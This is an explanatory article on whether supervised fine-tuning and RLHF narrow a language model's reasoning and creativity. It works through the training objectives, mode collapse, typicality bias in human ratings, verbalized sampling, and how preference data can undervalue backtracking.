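# Do supervised fine-tuning and RLHF limit a language model's reasoning and creativity?

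## How human examples and ratings train a model, and what critics say they miss

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, given the text so far. Developers build one in two phases. The first, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and produces a base model. The second, post-training, covers all later training and turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Two standard post-training methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce answers that score highly with a second model trained to imitate human judgement.

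Critics of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF argue that human examples and ratings cannot teach a model to solve novel or abstract problems. They also argue that this data pulls the model's answers toward familiar styles, and that the training reduces its reasoning ability or originality. Each criticism depends on some detail of how the training works.

### One prompt through the pipeline

OpenAI set the pattern that most of the industry followed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

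A base model may well respond to that prompt with another writing exercise instead of a story, because such lines often appear in lists of exercises on the web. The model may be capable of writing a bear story, but it was never trained to answer requests.

SFT supplies that tie. A contractor writes a bear story, and training adjusts the model to make that story more probable as a response to the prompt. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the example, the loss from which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, begin their survey of the method. For a single example it is

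$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the example answer in order. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. The contractor's next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gives it one in a hundred. The formula has no term for quality, so the model gets no credit for a different bear story, even a better one.

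People usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them. In the next stage the tuned model therefore writes several bear stories and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Such preference data record which answer won, without saying by how much. To get from wins to scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it amounts to

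$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are unobserved scores for the two answers. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.73 when A scores 1 higher and 0.95 when A scores 3 higher. A reward model, often a copy of the SFT model altered to output a single number, then learns to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

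From here on the reward model stands in for the contractor. The language model writes a bear story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability toward stories that score well. The RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

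In this expression, $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model, frozen at the start of this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this KL penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

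The objective has an exact solution:

$$\text{new probability} = \text{old probability} \times \frac{e^{\text{reward}/\beta}}{Z}$$

where the old probability is the reference model's, and $Z$, a constant for each prompt, merely makes the new probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A story that was rare before can become common, while a story with no probability at all stays at zero. On paper, then, RLHF reweights what the SFT model could already write. Real training only approximates this solution, and because every prompt shares the same parameters, a change made for bear stories can alter answers to requests that nobody rated.

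Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same solution to avoid a separate reward model. The solution ties an answer's reward to the ratio between its new and old probabilities, so developers can train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's. $\beta$ again controls how far the model may drift.

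Distillation uses the same loss as SFT, but another model, usually a stronger one, writes the example answers. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes a newer "on-policy" form, in which the student model writes the answer and the teacher model scores it token by token.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks a final answer or runs a test. The model attempts a problem several times, and in the most common version, training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. RLVR became famous with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) aims to ease this built-in limit.

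### The 2022 recipe and the 2023 hypothesis

InstructGPT needed little human data compared with pretraining. About 40 contractors supplied the labels for roughly 13,000 prompts used in supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 used to train the reward model. The reinforcement-learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

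The same paper includes early evidence for the critics' view. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including two reading comprehension tests and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement-learning stage, without lowering contractors' ratings.

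A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, asked how much post-training adds. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, without RLHF. Most of the examples came from community forums such as Stack Exchange, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with those of released chat models, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers took this as strong support for what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with users.

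That reading claims more than the experiment shows, because a preference test on requests for advice, recipes and stories is a poor measure of whether a model can solve a hard problem. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) grants that such demonstrations show superficial methods working to a certain degree, but objects that they don't measure the extent. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the dispute to undefined terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", which supporters and critics each define as they like.

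The hypothesis also makes it hard to hold all the criticisms at once. If tuning mostly teaches format, it will not teach new methods of reasoning, as the critics say, but it should not destroy much of the model's existing reasoning ability either.

### Three claims that evidence can test separately

Critics claim that human examples do not contain the methods that novel problems need. Phan and colleagues explain how this can limit training on mathematics and similar tasks. Human solutions tend to be terse and unlike the reasoning the model would produce itself, so raising their probability can lead to superficial imitation or memorisation. Yu and colleagues likewise list overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of plain SFT. The claim would be weakened if a model tuned on human examples solved kinds of problem absent from those examples, and solved more of them than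 its base model did with the same number of attempts. The comparison with the base model is essential because the tuned model may have learned the method in pretraining.

Critics claim that judges favour familiar answers, and that training on their choices makes a model's answers more alike. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build this kind of data, reports that preference objectives often concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred responses, reducing diversity and creativity. Evidence against the claim would be that judges show no preference for the more familiar of two equally good answers, or that models trained on human ratings give as wide a range of acceptable answers as their base models. The comparison should count only acceptable answers because a base model that drifts into gibberish also produces varied output.

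One criticism is that post-training removes abilities the base model had. Evidence would count against this if the tuned model matched its base model on the task in question, whether each had one attempt or several hundred. It would also count against it if the tuned model did worse but rewording the prompt restored its performance, because the model must then still have the ability.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Ratings could make all of a model's bear stories sound the same without affecting its mathematics, and examples could fail to teach it a new method without making it worse at an old one.

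### Never taught, hidden or lost

A wrong answer from a tuned model has at least three possible explanations. If the model never learned the skill, neither it nor the base model solves the problem, however many times they try. If tuning hid the skill, the tuned model seldom shows it in ordinary use but does with other prompts or more attempts. If tuning destroyed the skill, the base model solves the problem, but the tuned model fails even with other prompts and more attempts until it is taught the skill again.

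Researchers often separate these cases with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the measure its standard form. For each problem they drew $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged over problems the quantity

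$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model's true chance of success on one attempt is $p$, and attempts are independent, the formula estimates $1-(1-p)^k$. Chen and colleagues warn that substituting a measured success rate for $p$ gives a biased result. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the attempts must be independent, with each answer drawn separately from the model.

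Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 0.92. If training reduces the success rate to once in 10,000, that chance falls to $1 - 0.9999^{256}$, or 0.025. The ability would probably seem lost on a test that allows 256 attempts, but a test with 50,000 would almost certainly find it. Whether an ability is classed as hidden or lost therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

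A version of OpenAI's programming model Codex solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one attempt at each, and produced at least one right answer for 77.5% of them with 100 attempts. Someone who can't check the answers gets little of that gain. Choosing the one of the 100 whose tokens the model rated most probable on average solved 44.5%. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that low randomness in sampling worked best for a single attempt and much higher randomness for 100, so comparing two models at the same setting can favor either one.

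When fine-tuning makes a model worse at a task, it is hard to tell whether the skill was hidden or lost. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues tuned small base models with SFT and then DPO on human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, could already summarise. Before any tuning, a judging model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time. That figure fell to 20% after 230 human-rated examples, then rose to 42% at 6,000 and 53% at 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set degrades an existing skill before enough data accumulate to improve on it. These scores alone don't show whether the skill was hidden or lost, because several thousand further examples could have uncovered it or taught it again. The same uncertainty applies to the alignment tax in InstructGPT, where extra pretraining updates prevented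 most of the damage but didn't show what the damaged model could still do.

Base models have also become a less clean starting point than they were in 2022, because pretraining can now include data that resembles post-training data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip maker Nvidia, lists synthetic data in the style of SFT examples among the model's pretraining sources.

### How much of the data still comes from people

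Critics object to human data, but models now write most of the example answers. Lambert judges that synthetic data has largely replaced human data for SFT because strong models write better answers at scale than most people can, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is an unusually open account of such a recipe. Its SFT data include 3.7 million mathematics samples with answers by DeepSeek models, and 3.5 million programming samples with reasoning by an open OpenAI model. For chat, Nvidia took opening prompts from collections of real conversations. One model then wrote candidate answers and played the user in later turns, and a reward model picked the best candidate.

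People play a peripheral role in that recipe. They wrote the competition problems and reported many of the software bugs that the models worked on, and outside vendors helped curate search tasks that take 50 to 100 searches each. After SFT, the model went through RLVR and then distillation from more than ten specialist teacher models.

Human ratings have remained in use more than human-written answers have. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning still ends with an RLHF stage, after RLVR and a stage for software engineering. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained an "alignment teacher" for Nemotron 3.5 Super mainly with RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. Human ratings often influence the model indirectly. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the preference data combine two human-rated collections with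 a synthetic safety set, but a language model compares the answers during training.

Cost explains much of the shift. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30 and a synthetic example, including the conversation itself, costs one to two cents. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs from one to more than ten dollars and a model's costs less than a cent. Song adds that quality is also a reason, because human raters often disagree too much on complex reasoning or code to give a reliable signal. Even so, Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that post-training still relies heavily on paid annotators, many of them experts. They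 cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, which supplies such data, expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, up from about $870 million the year before.

Any single percentage for the industry's split between human and synthetic data would be a guess. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its disclosure template for AI developers lists synthetic data as a source they must report, but developers need only give the size of their training data within broad ranges. The split also depends on whether it is measured by spending or by number of examples. At the prices that Banerjee and colleagues use, a developer who spent 90% of a budget on human ratings for a helpfulness task would still have about 14 synthetic examples for every human one.

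Their experiment also tested whether human data are worth the price. They tuned three base models on human or synthetic preferences at equal cost, up to 1,000 dollars, and the synthetic data matched or beat every human source at helpfulness. With 13,000 dollars of human ratings, two of the three models overtook the best synthetic result at helpfulness, but none did at summarising. A language model rated the outputs, and neither task calls for novel reasoning, so the result is better evidence about cost than about the critics' case.

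When a model wrote the examples, a failure to learn new methods points more to training by imitation, or to the teacher model's limits, than to human writers. People still influence the teacher models through pretraining text and often through ratings. The claim about familiar answers has a more direct link to people, because the reward models that score and select answers often learned from people's choices.

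## Why preference training concentrates on familiar answers

We can use the exact solution of the RLHF objective to work out when training preserves variety among good answers and when it pushes the model toward mode collapse. In mode collapse, the model's answers concentrate on one or a few likely responses even when many would be acceptable.

### The target of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, write the solution as $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. A short derivation shows why no other distribution does better. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. The RLHF objective is the average of $r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over answers from the model in training, $\pi$. Substituting the expression for $r(y)$ cancels the reference model and leaves

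$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity for language models. Maximising reward under a KL penalty therefore means matching $\pi^*$, whose shape determines how varied a perfectly trained model's answers would be.

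Because $Z$ is the same for every answer, it drops out of the ratio between any two:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and answer A scores 0.5 higher than answer B. The last factor is then $e^5$, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 148. If the two answers were equally likely before training, A now has 99.3% of their combined probability. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means judges chose A only 62% of the time. The optimum exaggerates the judges' preference whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

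If A and B have equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. A bear story that was three times as likely as another, equally good one stays three times as likely, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The formula does not always favour the common answer either. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, an answer 100 times rarer than another becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is more than 0.46 higher. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested this in a small simulation with two good answers, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the rarer answer would become more likely when $\beta$ fell below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. A drift toward familiar answers therefore needs some further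 cause.

### A small bias in the ratings

One candidate is that judges do not score equally good answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour the more typical of two such answers. They cite findings from psychology that people come to like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They call the resulting tendency typicality bias, and model the reward as

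$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. A base model's log-probability serves as a measure of typicality because the model learned from so much ordinary text.

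Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bias into a power. The factor $e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and it multiplies the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already in the formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the power is 5. Raising each probability to the fifth power and dividing by the sum of the results gives new shares of about 92%, 7% and 1%. This requires only a mild bias in the judges. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, they choose the most common joke over the least common one 59% of the time.

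The single power is a simplification, because the KL penalty usually measures distance from the SFT model, not the base model. The formula then multiplies the two models' probabilities instead of combining them into one power, but typical answers still gain probability.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than a response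 one standard deviation less typical than its rival. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

*Verbalized Sampling* also includes a broader but looser check on four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The pattern also held in the one dataset judged by GPT-4, so replacing human judges with a model may not remove the bias. However, the check did not control for quality, and good answers may simply be more probable than bad ones.

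Matching answers on correctness only partly solves that problem. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and if clearer answers are also more probable, some of the measured $\alpha$ reflects good judgement instead of bias.

The estimates are also a poor guide to how much sharpening to expect in a real model. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is that average multiplied by the number of tokens. For a 200-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.57/200 on the total. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the power is then only 1.03 for 200-token answers and about 1.29 for 20-token jokes. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the power is 3.85 even for 200-token answers. There is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but the measured preference could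 produce anything from a slight narrowing to a severe one.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues predicted that if training has narrowed the answers to each prompt to the most typical one, a request for one joke should yield the most typical joke. In their illustration, five separate requests for a coffee joke all produce the one about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. A single request for five jokes should yield the most typical *list* of jokes, which contains several different ones. A request for five jokes with their probabilities, which the researchers call verbalized sampling, should yield something close to the spread of jokes that the model learned in pretraining.

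The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each method produced 30 responses per prompt. The researchers scored variety by converting the responses into numerical vectors that represent meaning and measuring how far apart the vectors were, with 100% as the maximum. In a separate study, people rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

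| Measure of variety | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

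Verbalized sampling raised the automatic score to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of single requests. Average quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell slightly, from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems and from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories. Results varied widely between models. The quality score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7, while the score for Llama 3.1 70B's poems fell from 48.7 to 41.5. Versions that had the model reason first or continue over several turns did better on poems in both variety and quality.

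Much of the gain comes from asking for a list, even without probabilities. By the automatic score, a plain list produced about two thirds of the improvement on poems, three fifths on stories and nine tenths on jokes. For two of the nine models with individual poem results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the plain list scored slightly higher than the list with probabilities. The human ratings give more support for including probabilities, at least for stories, where raters saw almost no benefit from a plain list.

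Zhang and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect an advantage from asking the model to state probabilities. Picking at random from a plain list gives every item the same chance. Stated probabilities could in principle reproduce the base model's uneven spread, but only if the model states them accurately.

Asking a model for a list produces more varied answers, but some of the added answers are weaker. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on a set of open-ended prompts. It collected 50 answers to each prompt, either by asking for one answer at a time or by asking for every answer the model could think of. With a model picked at random for each prompt, asking for a list doubled the average number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and it declined over the course of a list.

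Variety can still be useful when each answer is a little worse. In one experiment in *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions, another model solved them, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the solved questions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time lowered the average to 26.1%, while training on questions from plain lists raised it to 30.5%, and from lists with probabilities to 32.7%.

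Verbalized sampling is a weak test of typicality bias, though, because any process that concentrates a model's answers prompt by prompt would produce the same result, whether the cause was biased ratings, a low $\beta$ or supervised fine-tuning. It is better evidence of what happened to the missing answers. Zhang and colleagues report that their method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety without any retraining. At least that much was hidden rather than lost, since a prompt can't restore jokes the model can no longer produce. The remaining third may be lost, or a better prompt might recover it. A similar score for variety does not show that the tuned model can reach the *same* answers as its base model, or that it has kept any particular reasoning skill.

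### Collapse without biased judges

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent concentration, because the result also depends on the reference model. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, and the reward model reproduces that split exactly, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimum multiplies the two proportions for each drink: 0.9 × 0.3 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.7 for tea. After rescaling, the tuned model suggests coffee 79% of the time, although most people prefer tea.

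The more strongly the reference model favors one response over another, the less the judges' preferences affect the tuned model. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually ignores a minority preference because the reference model gave it almost no probability. They checked for this kind of imbalance in Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference models very often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even.

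That evidence is about exact strings of text, so it shows only a limited amount about opinions. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the response gets longer. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance. Even if a model suggests tea half the time, a particular long recommendation of tea can be far less probable than a short recommendation of coffee, because the model can recommend tea in many different wordings.

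To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that a perfectly trained model would match the proportions in the reward model. Used alone, the bonus also spreads probability over meaningless text, so they apply it only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability and keep the KL penalty for the rest. In their tests with $\beta$ at 1, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Matching the public's split makes sense for drinks or jokes, but not for questions with a right answer.

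GX-Chen and colleagues, in a 2026 ICLR paper, attribute this concentration to the training objective itself. They note that low values of $\beta$ are common and magnify tiny differences in reward. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by more than $10^{43}$, even though a gap that size means judges chose that answer just 52.5% of the time. A model that solved this objective perfectly would give essentially one answer, so better optimisation or more computing power would not restore variety. The size of the rewards matters as much as $\beta$, since the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$.

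Raising $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model, including its bad answers, and still doesn't make a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrated the resulting concentration by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up outputting only one number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. A program assigned the rewards, so human taste did not contribute to the collapse.

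This result goes beyond what the formula alone predicts, unless the base model's preference for 1 was already extreme, because equally rewarded answers should keep their old ratio. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. For an idealised learner that maximises average reward, they derive

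$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$, and $a_i$ is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Imagine two correct answers with probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a wrong one with 10%. If correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.9 and both correct answers have an $a$ of 0.1. The common one gets a push of 0.06 and the other only 0.03, so the gap between them widens although they are equally good. The model produces the common answer more often, and training therefore reinforces it more often.

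The equation has no KL term. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward the reference model's, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small. A real training run may stop long before the penalty takes effect. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by how often the answer appears, which removes the advantage common answers have.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of rare good answers just enough to make them as probable as common ones at the optimum. With this change, many runs in the task with two numbers produced 1 and 2 about equally often. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on prompts from real chatbot conversations. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average number of distinct answers only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with another, so an objective whose optimum is collapsed doesn't necessarily cause much collapse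 in a given training run. The adjusted rewards raised the average to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of the KL penalty.

Researchers disagree about whether a different type of penalty would help. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that work on RLVR has overlooked alternatives to the standard KL divergence that could protect success over many attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues argue in effect that the type of penalty matters less than its strength and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities. Xiao and colleagues likewise find that the bias they identify persists under any of a broad family of divergences.

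### Small probabilities and finite samples

The strongest objection to the claim of collapse is that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that had some before training, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always greater than zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for KL-regularised training in general and concludes that a model trained this way cannot collapse onto a few responses.

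The proof is correct, but it sets no useful lower limit on the probability. The probability of the least common of the three coffee jokes falls from 20% to 0.94%, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 separate requests falls from 99.9% to about 25%. At odds of $10^{43}$ to one against, no feasible number of requests would produce the rarer answer. Some common sampling settings also discard the least probable tokens at each step, which reduces the probability of some answers to exactly zero.

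Changing the prompt changes the probabilities themselves, so it can bring back an answer that thousands more attempts at the original prompt would miss.

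## Why comparing answers can undervalue careful reasoning

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training on preference data can miss the best way to reason, because the data don't show how much better the winning answer was. This could happen even with unlimited comparisons from judges who never made mistakes and had no bias toward typical text. Zhao et al. expect this to harm mainly cautious habits such as backtracking, in which a model stops to check or revise its work. Backtracking can correct the answer to a hard problem, but it makes the answer to an easy one longer without making it better.

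### Choosing among existing strategies

Zhao and colleagues treat a base model as a fixed set of strategies learned in pretraining, such as calculating directly or checking every step. The model in effect sorts each question into an internal category, then picks a strategy based on the category. Post-training can change the sorting and the choice of strategy, but it can't add strategies. If this is right, badly chosen training data hide an ability rather than destroy it. Zhao and colleagues base this assumption partly on reports that distillation works even when the example reasoning contains mistakes, which suggests that the examples trigger a habit the model already has.

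Possible questions far outnumber categories, so questions that need different treatment end up in the same category. A model often can't tell from the wording of a mathematics problem whether a direct solution will work.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a similar choice in models trained on a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions. Opening words such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, with longer answers and better results on mathematics benchmarks. In one case, however, a model did better when it opened with "To" and reasoned directly, even though it mostly backtracked by default.

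### How the best strategy can lose

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three strategies and three questions. The model can't distinguish the questions, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The quality scores below are one set that fits their example.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total quality | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
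| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The last column applies the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up points based on rank, with questions in place of voters. On each question, the best strategy gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A comes first twice and last once, for 4 points. C comes second every time, for 3 points, so it loses to A despite having the highest total quality.

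Standard RLHF can produce the same ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, defined as an answer's average chance of beating another answer, when the model's input omits something that affected the judgements, such as who the judge was. In this example, it omits which question the judge was looking at. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score. Against the other two strategies, A wins 67% of the time, C 50% and B 33%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results gives scores of about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the RLHF objective, training would then multiply the odds of A over C by more than 100.

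Real reward models take the question as input. If the judges are perfectly consistent, though, their choices on each question reveal only how the strategies rank. A reward model with a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite, would then space the best, middle and worst strategies evenly on every question. Averaged over the three questions, A would still score higher than C and come first.

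Backtracking resembles C if it is seldom the best response to a particular question but rarely a disaster. There is good evidence that most backtracking changes nothing. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten problems and found that the vast majority of it corrected no error. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, yet about 87% of the time they proposed only one distinct answer.

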